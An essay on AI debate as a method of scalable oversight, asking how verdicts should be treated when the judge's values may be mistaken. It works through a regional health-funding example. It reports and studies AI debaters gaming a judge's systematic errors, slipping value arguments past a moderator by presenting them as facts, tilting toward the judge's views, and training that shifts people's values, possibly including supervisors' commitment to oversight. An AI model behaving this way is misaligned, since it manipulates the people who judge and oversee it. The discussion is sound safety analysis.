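# Trusting AI debate verdicts when the judge's values are mistaken

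## How a debate verdict depends on the judge's values

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people struggle to answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, usually a human but sometimes a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winning answer, called the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts it among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of training and checking systems that may be more capable than their supervisors.

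*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that experimenters have mostly tried debate on questions with a known answer. Many of the questions people want help with don't have one. Whether a city should spend money on flood walls or on clinics depends on facts about floods and clinics, and on what the city's officials care about and how much. On a question like that, the verdict can be no better than the values the judge brings to the debate or picks up from it.

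### From question to verdict

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The winner receives a reward at the loser's expense, so over many rounds of training each system learns whatever raises its chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their version the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, but later experimenters often assign the sides.

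OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, illustrates debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The full case for Bali would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. But a strong opponent chose that path. If Bali had a worse flaw than the passport problem, Alice would have raised it, so a single short debate is evidence about the paths not taken.

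Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues think this needs to be tested in each setting. Where it holds, they hope the best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

The mathematical version of the argument makes the role of the judge's values easier to see. It represents the judge as a procedure H that reads a question q and returns yes or no. The judge's unaided verdict is H(q). If an AI system may add one supporting statement x, the outcome is yes whenever H(q, x) is yes for some x. If an opponent may then reply with y, the outcome is yes only if there is some x for which H(q, x, y) is yes whatever the reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another "some" or "every". With enough statements, a judge capable only of quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems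 that includes perfect play in board games of limited length.

H stays in the middle of the formula, however many layers surround it. The proof begins by choosing an H that suits the problem, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats judges as limited but free of error. But nobody chooses a human judge's values to suit the problem. If the judge undervalues some group of people, or could be persuaded to by a clever argument, that flaw is part of H.

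### Two programmes and one weight

Suppose an official has money for one of two health programmes, asks for a debate on which to fund, and acts as the judge. Programme A would save 100 people in the official's own region, while Programme B would save 150 people in the next one. The official counts each life at home as 1 and each life outside the region as w, a number between 0 and 1.

Programme A is then worth 100 and programme B is worth 150w. At w = 0.5, A wins by 100 to 75. At w = 1, B wins by 150 to 100. The two programmes are worth the same when 150w = 100, so the verdict flips at w = 2/3.

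Facts can still decide the debate if they are surprising enough. B beats A whenever it saves more than 100/w people, which means more than 200 for an official with w = 0.5. A debater who could show that B would save 210 would win by 105 to 100 without changing the official's values. But suppose both debaters and the official accept the figures of 100 and 150, and nothing else about the programmes is in dispute. B's debater can then win honestly only with a value argument, which is an argument that the judge should change what they care about, or how much. For example, the debater might argue that where people live has no bearing on how bad their deaths are. If that persuades the official to raise w to 0.7, B wins by 105 to 100.

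Whether B's debater may say so depends on the rules. Under a fixed-values rule, the debaters take the judge's stated values as given and argue only about facts and implications, and A wins. An open-values rule also allows value arguments, so B may win even though the programmes and the facts are the same. Value arguments can also help A. An official who started at w = 1 might hear from A's debater that public servants owe more to their own residents, settle on w = 0.6, and fund A by 100 to 90.

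The original hope for debate doesn't help much in choosing between these rules, because neither debater is lying. An instruction to reward the most useful true statement doesn't settle the choice either, because the official would first need to know whether "a life counts the same everywhere" is true. Irving and colleagues raised this difficulty when they asked whether people would prove "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments", and they left the answer to experiment.

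The holiday debate also depends on the judge's values, but it doesn't have this problem. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) gives a version in which one debater complains that Bali is too hot and the other answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The debaters treat this preference as another fact about the judge, which seems right because the holiday is the judge's own. By contrast, the weight the official gives to outsiders decides whether other people live.

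Debaters may also adapt to the judge when they choose which side to defend. Carro and colleagues gave four language models 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions on which each model had shown a stable view, and described to the model a judge likely to hold the opposite view. For instance, they told a model that put duty above retribution that its judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge described. The actual judge was another model instructed to stay objective, so this is evidence about how debaters choose sides, not about how such judges would rule. Still, if both debaters in the funding case could choose freely and knew that the official's weight was 0.5, both might argue for A.

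### Advice and training

Some verdicts serve as advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people first recorded whether they thought a claim was true and how confident they were. They then questioned two AI debaters over three rounds and gave a final judgment with written reasons. If the official had used debate this way, a mistaken weight would have spoiled only one decision. That decision could have been serious, but a person would have made it, and a colleague who read the transcript could still have objected.

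When a debate verdict is used as a training signal, the judge's mistake also affects what the model learns. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes a recent setup at Google DeepMind in which one model learns to play both a generator that solves a mathematics problem and a critic that argues the solution is wrong. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times. The generator's reward is r, the fraction of votes it wins, and the critic's is 1 − r, so if six of the eight votes go to the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training then makes whatever earned the reward more likely. When the researchers left the critic out, the generator learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors, meaning errors that a judge makes in the same direction every time. Averaging eight votes reduces random variation but not these errors,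 so a judge whose w is always 0.5 will still vote for A all eight times.

Adding other judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of training on rewards from AI judges, cautions that combining several judges reduces their individual quirks but leaves their shared biases. A panel drawn entirely from the official's region might well weigh things as the official does.

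Irving and colleagues note that a trained system can state its answer without running the rest of the debate. A later user who asks where to spend a health budget would then get an answer shaped by thousands of verdicts at w = 0.5, but would see no transcript in which the weight comes up. Because human judges are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues also propose letting a second model judge most of the debates, and since it would be trained to predict the human's verdicts, it would learn the same weight.

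Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), who study debate as a source of reward labels in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish two kinds of error. A judge who approves a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge who rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. When the judge must choose between answers A and B, a mistaken verdict makes both errors at once. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) makes the general point, for a related scheme, that the training target is value as the judge measures it, which may differ both from what is correct and from what the people in charge really value.

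### Four senses of "mistaken"

Kenton and colleagues could tell when their judge was wrong because they had the answers to the mathematics problems. They warn that value judgments may be different because they lack "an objective truth anchor". The funding case has no answer key for w, and someone who calls the official's 0.5 mistaken could be judging it by any of four standards.

The most modest standard is the judge's other commitments. The official may also believe that where people live makes no difference to how much their deaths matter, or may have demanded equal treatment last year when the neighbouring region was handing out the money. Either would conflict with the 0.5, but the official could restore consistency by dropping the principle instead, so pointing out the conflict doesn't show which of the two was the error.

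A more demanding standard is what the judge would still believe at reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's particular judgments and general principles fit together after full information and long thought. The philosopher John Rawls proposed the method for reaching it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person starts from considered judgments, made while well informed, calm and without a stake in the result, then looks for principles that would account for them and revises both in turn until they agree. In the narrow version, this mostly makes the person's existing opinions consistent. In the wide version, the person also considers every plausible principle and the arguments for and against it, and can end up with completely different views. Irving and Askell offer something close to the wide version as a possible definition of what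 an AI system should aim for, namely the answer people would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their biases.

By this standard, 0.5 is mistaken if the official would abandon it at the end of that process, but it is hard to tell whether they would. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all the relevant principles and arguments, and he accepted that the course of a person's reflection may affect where it ends. One line of thought might lead the official to w = 1, while another might leave them at 0.5 with a well-developed theory of what officials owe to their residents. Irving and Askell concede that the idea may not be well defined for actual humans.

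Someone else might call a value mistaken because most people reject it. A survey could settle that, but the result might depend on whom it covers. Residents of the official's region might favour 0.5 while residents of both regions together favour something higher. If most people put w at 0.5, a generous official who puts it at 1 is mistaken under this standard. The standard also counts every early opponent of a popular prejudice as mistaken, which many people will find hard to accept.

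Finally, a value might be false by a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. On this view, w = 0.5 could be wrong even if the official were perfectly consistent, had reflected for a lifetime, and everybody agreed. Philosophers dispute whether such moral facts exist. Those who think they do can treat reflective equilibrium as evidence about them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard worry that a set of beliefs may fit together well and still be fiction. Irving and Askell take no side. They distinguish training AI to find actions that humans consider good from training it to find actions that are good in an objective and universal sense, which they say is "not yet available as a target for AI training". Their remark is about what trainers can aim at, and it leaves open whether moral truths exist. Even if they do, every label in the training data would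 still come from somebody's judgment.

### Four answers to a mistaken judge

If the official's weight of 0.5 may be a mistake, the designers of a debate could respond in four ways. They could use a fixed-values rule, which accepts the official's values as they are and returns A. They could let B's debater try to persuade the official to raise the weight above 2/3, and let A's debater answer. They could choose the judges or the form of the questions so that the error affects the verdict less, without trying to change the official's mind. Or they could have the debate report that the verdict is A when w is below 2/3 and B when it is above, perhaps along with how likely each weight is to be the right one.

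## The case for following the judge's values as they stand

Under a fixed-values rule, the official who counts a life outside the region as 0.5 gets Programme A, and neither debater tries to change the official's mind about the weight. People who think 0.5 is wrong can still defend this rule if they believe that AI systems competing for a reward shouldn't be the ones to correct the weight.

### How the rule works in practice

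The official writes down their values before the debate begins, and ideally before seeing the figures. Otherwise they could pick whichever weight gives the answer they already want. The statement has to be precise enough to determine the verdict. "I put local people first" fits both w = 0.5 and w = 0.9, but these weights give different verdicts. At 0.9, Programme B wins by 135 to 100.

Both debaters see the statement. A moderator, who may be a person or another AI model, reads each turn before the official does and deletes any value arguments. B's debater can argue that B would save 210 people instead of 150, or that the figure of 100 for A counts some patients twice. It can also explain what the official's weight implies, such as that a programme in the next region has to save more than twice as many people as a local one to win. But the moderator deletes the claim that where people live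 doesn't affect how bad their deaths are. A's debater also can't argue that public servants owe more to their own residents, even though the official may well agree.

The verdict then reads "Programme A, given a weight of 0.5 on lives outside the region". A colleague who would use a weight of 1 can see that the verdict may not apply to them. If the verdict becomes a training label, the trainers can keep the condition attached, so that the model learns that A is better given that weight rather than better in general. A later user would then know which weight the answer assumed, as long as the model stated it.

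The rule also changes how a debater might cheat. When everyone accepts the figures, B's debater can't win honestly, so its best chance is to exaggerate and convince the official that B would save more than 200 people. But A's debater can check and attack an exaggerated figure, and Irving and colleagues designed debate for disputes of that kind.

### Who has the authority to revise a value

A government appointed the official, gave them the budget and can dismiss them. The company that trained the debaters has no such mandate. If its debaters persuaded officials across a country to move from 0.5 to 0.7, a company that voters can't remove would have changed how the country spends its health budget.

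OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contains a similar worry. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under it, models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a set order of priority, even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI instead trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

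Gabriel (2020) gives the philosophical argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI that people with different moral views could each accept for their own reasons, rather than trying to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He thinks it very unlikely that any current theory captures the whole truth, because each of the main Western candidates either has implications that people find hard to accept or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory and had good reason to be confident in it couldn't count on convincing everyone else, because people can reason well and still disagree about what matters, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. An AI system built on a single doctrine would therefore impose it on everyone who rejected it, and Gabriel fears that with a powerful technology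 this could lead to domination.

On this view, w = 1 being correct doesn't entitle a developer to build it into a system that advises officials. The argument less clearly rules out an open-values debate. A's debater could answer every value argument, and the official would still make the decision, so nobody would be imposing anything in the ordinary sense. A supporter of fixed values has to add that persuasion by a system that argues far better than its listener starts to resemble imposition, or shows the listener some disrespect.

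Gabriel's argument also doesn't support deferring to every judge. He accepts that designers may need to build in limits on practices that are oppressive or harmful to human life, even if most people in a society support them, and he considers human rights as a possible source of these limits. They would presumably rule out the values of an official who counted outsiders' deaths as a benefit. But human rights give little help in choosing between 0.5 and 0.7. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but don't settle which goals should come first, while rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support.

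The people in the next region never gave this official any authority. Gabriel discusses a test for such cases, Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. People who didn't know which region they lived in might want officials to count every life equally, because B saves more people. Or they might let officials favour their own region's residents, so that everyone has somebody looking after them. Either way, they would be choosing a rule for all officials, and this official's 0.5 would have authority only if it came from such a rule.

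A supporter of fixed values can accept this and hold fixed the weight the official is entitled to use, even if the official privately prefers another. If the regional council had voted for 0.8, the official should state 0.8, and B would win 120 to 100.

### Who could certify a better value

Suppose the debaters could make value arguments, and B's debater argued for w = 1 while A's argued for w = 0.6. No one could tell whether the debate had improved the official's values without knowing which weight was better, and the debaters' intelligence doesn't settle that. OpenAI grants that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective measures of success, such as mathematics, but holds that it doesn't determine which ethical trade-offs to make. A debater can prove that the official made an arithmetic mistake, but it can only argue that a weight of 0.5 is too low.

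But nobody has shown that the official's weight of 0.5 is right either. Gabriel himself warns that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people could be mistaken. Not knowing the right weight is therefore not enough reason to keep 0.5 as the default, and supporters of fixed values need a further reason.

One possible reason to follow judges' values as they stand is that separate mistakes are easier to notice than shared ones. If a hundred officials set their own weights, some will set them too low and others too high, and they can compare them. If they all consult the same debaters, their weights may all shift in the same direction, leaving no one whose different answer could make the others reconsider. This reason is much weaker when the verdicts are used to train a model, because the values of a few judges then reach everyone who uses it.

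In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest another response to ignorance. When an answer depends on a disagreement between people, an AI system can choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or hand the question back to people for more deliberation. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback, though perhaps not the best choice. The official could ask the two regions to agree on a weight before holding the debate, but neither programme would save anyone while the regions negotiated.

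### What a reward for changing values teaches

Let w′ be the official's weight at the end of an open-values debate. If everyone accepts the figures, B's debater is rewarded when w′ is above 2/3, and A's debater is rewarded when it is below 2/3. The reward doesn't depend on the right weight, if there is one. In the next debate, the same system may have to defend the local programme, and it will then be rewarded for pushing the official the other way. Over thousands of debates, training would strengthen a general ability to shift people's values in whichever direction earns the reward. This danger is practical, since chatbots have already shifted people's moral views in experiments.

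A supporter of open values could hope that better values are easier to defend, just as the truth is supposed to be easier to defend than a lie. The reward would then favour better values without anyone having to identify them. This may be true, but it is hard to test without already knowing the correct w.

The same reward also trains debaters to change the judge's beliefs about facts in whichever direction wins, so the supporter of fixed values has to explain why values are different. One difference is that later evidence tends to expose false beliefs about facts. An official who wrongly believes that B will save 210 people may find out when it saves 150. But an official whom a debater has persuaded to adopt a worse weight will use that weight to assess the results, and so may be satisfied with them.

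People's values also affect whether they keep AI systems under control. A system that could make an official care less about outsiders might also be able to make its supervisors care less about oversight. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman treat human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anyone who shares that concern has a reason not to train systems to win debates by changing what their supervisors want.

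### OpenAI's Model Spec on intent and agency

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions run out, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The revised guidance rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

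These aims can conflict when a person seems to be making a mistake. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's new passage on such cases. OpenAI wants its model to consider how users might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and to raise such considerations when appropriate. For example, the model can mention that a user may regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would be substituting its own judgment, which OpenAI says risks "paternalism or worse". Mowshowitz takes the position to be that the AI should warn people who are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

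A model that followed this guidance couldn't replace the official's 0.5 with 0.7 on the ground that the official would reach that figure after enough reflection. It could still ask whether the official had thought about the families in the next region, a question that the moderator in a fixed-values debate might well strike out. So the Spec supports leaving the decision to the official, but it doesn't require anyone to keep quiet about values.

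OpenAI wrote this guidance for a model that assists a user, not for a debater. When it released an earlier version of the Spec in February 2025, OpenAI wanted models to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. A debater always has an agenda, because it gains only if its side wins. A supporter of fixed values could therefore let a disinterested assistant raise a moral consideration but forbid a debater to do so.

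### Biases that a fixed weight leaves in place

The rule assumes the official can state their values well. Irving and Askell expect direct answers to questions about values to come mostly from fast, intuitive thinking. They suggest people may answer more accurately when asked which option they prefer in light of a particular argument. An official who has to name a weight without preparation may give a number they have hardly thought about. A supporter of the rule can reply that the official should take a week and talk to colleagues, residents and people from the next region. The rule only prevents help from systems that benefit from the answer.

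A carefully chosen weight still doesn't control how the official treats evidence. Irving and Askell warn that debate may act as an amplifier. A judge who is willing to correct a bias once someone reveals it could end up giving unbiased verdicts. But a judge who has an ethical bias and is happy to hear it reinforced could make the debates even more biased, and the debaters would learn to exploit this. They imagine a system that learns to express policy arguments in coded racial language because this makes the arguments more convincing.

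This can happen even when nobody argues about values. Suppose the official has stated w = 0.8, so B should win by 120 to 100. A's debater suggests that hospitals in the next region inflate their figures. The official has never trusted those hospitals and marks 150 down to 120 without asking for evidence. B is now worth 96, so A wins. The moderator has no reason to intervene, because the suggestion is about a fact. The verdict is labelled "given a weight of 0.8", but it is the one that someone with a weight of 0.64 would reach from the true figures.

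If debate amplifies both the strengths and weaknesses of judges, Irving and Askell would expect it to work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it, though they call this model "only intuition". For questions about values, it isn't obvious what ability would put a judge above the threshold, since a person can be excellent at checking hospital statistics and still care too little about outsiders.

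A supporter of fixed values can reply that a judge like this is more dangerous under an open-values rule. A's debater could tell the official that outsiders matter less, without having to cast doubt on any hospitals, and an official who liked hearing this might lower the weight on outsiders from 0.8 to 0.6. If the weight is fixed, A's debater has to make a factual accusation, which B's debater can answer with the hospitals' records. I think this is the best reply to the amplifier worry, but it works only if B's debater is good enough to expose the accusation and the official is willing to listen.

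B's debater should also be allowed to point out that the official asked for no evidence, since Irving and Askell consider exposing a judge's biases a legitimate move in a debate.

Debaters may also flatter a judge by arguing for the side the judge favours, as the models tended to do in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. To make sure the models had stable views to depart from, the researchers asked each model 300 questions five times, reworded the questions, and dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently. The models favoured the judge's side in both debate and consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

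The experiment used a neutral judge, so it doesn't show a biased judge's verdicts going wrong. The models were more persuasive to that judge when they defended their own views. But when another model compared their arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the debaters' own views as better, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards polish may therefore reward debaters for defending views they don't hold.

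This matters for the fixed-values rule, which requires debaters to know the judge's values. Supporters of the rule can limit the damage by assigning sides, so that one debater always argues for B. They can also tell the debaters the official's weight and nothing else about the official. A debater needs to know that w = 0.5 to work out what follows from it, but not that the official distrusts the neighbouring hospitals. The revised Model Spec draws a similar line for OpenAI's assistants. Newsroom America reports that users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks they would like it.

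### Where facts and values are hard to separate

Irving and Askell doubt that anyone can cleanly separate questions of fact from questions of value when building machine-learning models, which makes the moderator's job harder. A rule that mentions gender, for example, relies on a system's ability to recognise gender. They cite a study of commercial classifiers that made errors on 1% of white men but failed to recognise black women up to 34% of the time. Such a system could treat people very differently even when applying a rule written to treat everyone alike.

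The phrase "outside the region" causes similar trouble in the funding case. Suppose 60 of the 150 people whom B would save live in the next region but work and pay taxes in the official's own. If they count as residents, B is worth 60 + (0.5 × 90) = 105, and it beats A without any change to w. The verdict changes to B once more than 50 of the 150 count as residents. Knowing where these people work doesn't settle whether they are residents, because that also depends on what the official thinks they are owed.

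Or suppose B's debater says, perhaps truthfully, that most of the people B would save are children. The official's statement referred only to lives, not ages. If the moderator strikes out the remark, the official decides without knowing something they might consider important. If the moderator leaves it in, B's debater can make the official care more about B without arguing that they should.

A supporter of the rule could tell the moderator to judge arguments by their conclusions, striking any argument that the official should care more or less about something but leaving in facts that might happen to have this effect. The children's ages would stay, and the official could decide whether they mattered. The moderator would send an unclear term such as "resident" back to the official, who would settle its meaning before learning how this affected the result. Some rulings would still be doubtful,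 but courts manage to exclude prejudicial evidence even though lawyers argue about what is prejudicial.

Training makes doubtful rulings more serious. If debaters are rewarded for whatever gets past the moderator and wins, they will learn to present value arguments as facts. This weakens the safety argument, since a system that shifts values this way may be harder to catch than one that argues openly. The funding case can avoid the problem if the official rules only on how many people each programme would save and somebody else applies the original weight of 0.5. Then, even if the debate has changed how the official feels about outsiders, the verdict stays the same, provided the change hasn't affected their reading of the figures. But many moral questions don't reduce to one agreed weight and two numbers. When the official has to balance fairness, promises and suffering, they will use whatever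 values they have by the end of the debate.

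## The case for letting debaters argue against the judge's values

An official's values can still shift during a debate when value arguments are deleted, and the deletion leaves the other side unable to answer whatever shifted them. Supporters of an open-values rule would therefore let the debaters argue about values openly.

In the funding case, B's debater could tell the official that 0.5 is too low and explain why. A's debater would have equal time to defend 0.5 or argue for a lower weight. The official would write down a weight before and after the debate, along with any argument that changed it. The verdict might then read "Programme B, after the official raised w from 0.5 to 0.7 because 0.5 conflicted with an earlier decision". A colleague could look up that decision and judge whether the conflict was a good reason to raise the weight.

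### Judges who want to find their own mistakes

Few people want to keep a value they would recognise as a mistake. Irving and Askell build this into their definition of human values, which is roughly whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". By this definition, the 0.5 that the official wrote down is only evidence of what they value. If an hour of argument would lead the official to give it up and be glad to have done so, a debate that holds them to 0.5 gets their values wrong.

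Supporters of fixed values suggest that the official do this reflecting beforehand, by talking to colleagues and residents. But colleagues who work for the same region may share the official's blind spots, and most people dislike telling a superior that their sense of fairness is wrong. B's debater is rewarded only if it wins, so it has an incentive to find the strongest objection.

Argument is also how people approach reflective equilibrium. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of someone who would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a man in front of it to save the five. This person tries to reconcile the two judgments through an argument between voices with names like "anti-deontology" and "anti-utilitarianism", each attacking what the last one said. The essay supports AI debate because it suits this kind of deliberation.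 Someone who reflects alone has to argue every side, and will probably make a weaker case for the side they dislike.

A ban on value arguments would also have protected some terrible values. Suppose an eighteenth-century merchant had asked for a debate on which of two routes a slave ship should take, and had stated that the captives counted only as cargo. Under the ban, a debater could mention deaths on the longer route only as lost income, and the moderator would have to strike the objection that the merchant shouldn't be shipping people at all.

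Supporters of fixed values can exclude this case by treating human rights as a limit, an option Gabriel considers. But people established those rights partly by arguing with others who rejected them, and today's list may have gaps that will look just as bad later. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell similarly advise caution about any theory of moral progress that fixes what morality demands, because people can be wrong about it.

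### Internal and external reasons

A debate could allow value arguments without treating them all alike. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives a way to sort them in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), which distinguishes two readings of the claim that a person has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if doing it would serve one of the person's motives. On the external reading, it can be true whatever the person's motives are. Williams calls the full set of a person's motives S. It includes desires, but also loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to judge things good or bad, and it needn't be selfish.

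A person can be wrong about their internal reasons. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle, but he has no reason to, because that desire depends on a false belief. Deliberation can also change S, the person's set of motivations. Someone may lose a desire after imagining in detail what satisfying it would be like, perhaps "encouraged by the persuasions of others", and may gain a new one in the same way.

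Williams illustrates the external reading with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. He hates everything about military life, and sound deliberation from his own motives wouldn't lead him to enlist. The family might still say there is a reason for him to do so. Moving rhetoric might persuade Owen of this, but a defender of external reasons needs him to come to believe it by deliberating correctly, and he has no motive to deliberate from. Williams therefore suspects that such claims are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else, for instance that things would be better if Owen enlisted, and he calls the suggestion that Owen is being irrational "bluff".

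The same distinction applies to arguments about values. B's debater can sometimes reason soundly from something the official already cares about, such as treating people fairly. But if an official cared about nobody outside the region, even after learning all the facts and thinking hard, the debater would have no such starting point and could win them over only with something like the Wingraves' rhetoric.

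A cautious open-values rule could require each debater to name the commitment its argument starts from, and let the official say whether they hold it. This would partly answer the worry that persuasion by a superior arguer resembles imposition, since the official would be working out the consequences of their own commitments. But the requirement would exclude few arguments. Williams thinks there is no fixed line between rational thought and conversion, and most people care about both loyalty and fairness, so A's debater and B's debater would each find a commitment the official holds to argue from.

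The requirement might also exclude true arguments. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, argues against Williams that people should regard all reasons as external. If he is right, even the official who cares about nobody outside the region may have a reason to fund B, and the requirement would stop B's debater from saying so.

Philosophers also disagree about whether sound deliberation would lead everyone to the same desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), Michael Smith hopes that people would converge if they had full information and resolved their inner conflicts, while Richard Joyce replies that where they end up depends on the desires they started with. If Smith is right, a correct argument about values can start from desires that any judge already has. But if Joyce is right, two officials could hear the same perfect debate and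 settle on 0.5 and 1, and developers who trained a model on their verdicts would still have to choose between them.

### Three arguments against a weight of 0.5

B's debater might begin by pointing out an inconsistency in the official's values. Suppose that last winter the official had one rescue helicopter and two accidents, and sent it to save four people across the border instead of three at home. At w = 0.5, the four outsiders counted for only 2, so the official should have saved the three. The choice makes sense only if 4w was at least 3, so w had to be at least 0.75. At 0.75, Programme B wins by 112.5 to 100. If the official still thinks that choice was right, the weight of 0.5 looks mistaken.

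A's debater can answer that an emergency differs from a budget, because anyone able to rescue people in immediate danger should do so, whereas local residents paid the taxes that fund the health programmes. Or it can argue that the official sent the helicopter to the wrong place. Either way, the official now has to decide which judgment to give up to resolve an inconsistency they hadn't noticed before the debate.

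An analogy can help even if the official has never faced a similar choice. B's debater might describe a village that moved into the next region when a boundary changed ten years ago, and ask whether the villagers' deaths began to matter half as much that day. Most officials would probably say no. A's debater could reply that a parent may save their own child before two strangers, and that nobody accuses the parent of miscounting. The official then has to decide whether their relationship to residents is more like a parent's to a child or a nurse's to patients. Both analogies work through the imagination, as Williams described, by giving the official a more concrete sense of what a weight of 0.5 means.

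B's debater could also explain where the 0.5 weight came from. Perhaps the official inherited it from a predecessor, who chose it because they believed hospitals in the next region were turning away this region's patients. If the hospitals never did, the weight depends on a false belief, and the official is like the man with the petrol. Under a fixed-values rule, a moderator who judges arguments by their conclusions would strike this one out because its conclusion is that the weight is too low. But the official could check the hospital records and might be very glad to learn what they contain.

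Explaining where a value came from is a weaker argument against it when the explanation doesn't expose a false belief. Irving and Askell count in-group bias among the ethical biases that distort people's answers, and B's debater might say that the official favours people like themselves. But a value can have a disreputable origin and still be right. Both sides can also use this kind of argument. In *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, one voice dismisses the reluctance to push the man as an evolved aversion to close-up violence. Another replies that the wish to save more people may have evolved as a way of earning favours. A's debater could similarly suggest that the official is tempted to raise w to look generous.

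### The résumé test

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell sketched an experiment to test whether judges would drop a bias once a debate exposed it. It builds on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, randomly giving the applicants names that sounded White or African American. Otherwise identical résumés had significantly different chances of a reply depending on the name. The employers were in effect answering a direct question about whether to call an applicant back, and Irving and Askell proposed adding a few steps of debate. A debater who argued against an applicant because of their name might sound obviously racist, which might persuade at least some judges not to discriminate.

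The experimenters would need only the widely shared view that an applicant's name shouldn't affect whether they get a call. They wouldn't need to know which applicants deserved one. Suppose that judges working alone called back 60 of 100 applicants with one set of names and 50 of 100 with the other. If judges who read debates called back 55 of each, debate would have removed the 10-point gap, whether or not 55 was the right number. If they called back 62 and 45, debate would have widened the gap to 17 points.

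Irving and Askell concede that their experiment would differ from the original because the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study didn't know they were being studied. People who know that a researcher is watching may discriminate less. A skilled debater exploiting the bias also wouldn't mention the applicant's name. It might say the applicant wouldn't "fit in" and leave the judge to infer why. Irving and Askell warn that experiments with unpractised debaters could make honesty look like the winning strategy when better debaters would learn to lie successfully, so the debaters would need to practise against each other first.

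Even a clear success would support only part of the open-values rule. Many employers who discriminate by name believe that names shouldn't matter, so a debater who exposed the bias would be appealing to a value they already hold. The official, by contrast, may endorse 0.5 after careful thought. Success in correcting biases that judges already disapprove of might therefore not extend to mistaken values they endorse.

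### Whether argument has driven moral progress

People have given up values they were proud of, but it isn't clear how much argument had to do with it. In *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied the end of duelling, footbinding in China and the slave trade. A Barnes & Noble review of the book quotes him as finding that the arguments against each practice "were well known and clearly made" well before it ended. People weren't, in his words, "bowled over by new moral arguments".

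Appiah's explanation is that ideas of honour changed. He told Big Think that honour is an entitlement to respect under some code, and that it moves people to act because they care how they look to others. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How to stamp out evil*, footbinding survived all moral appeals and disappeared only when China's national honour seemed to be at stake. According to The Independent's *The Honour Code*, the Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829 while prime minister, although the church had long considered duelling immoral. Less than thirty years later, nobody could have imagined a prime minister doing so.

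If Appiah is right, B's debater might do better to warn the official that newspapers will call the region heartless. Training would reinforce this tactic if it won debates. The official might then raise w to 0.7 for a reason unrelated to how much outsiders' lives matter. A's debater could likewise appeal to local pride to persuade the official to lower the weight.

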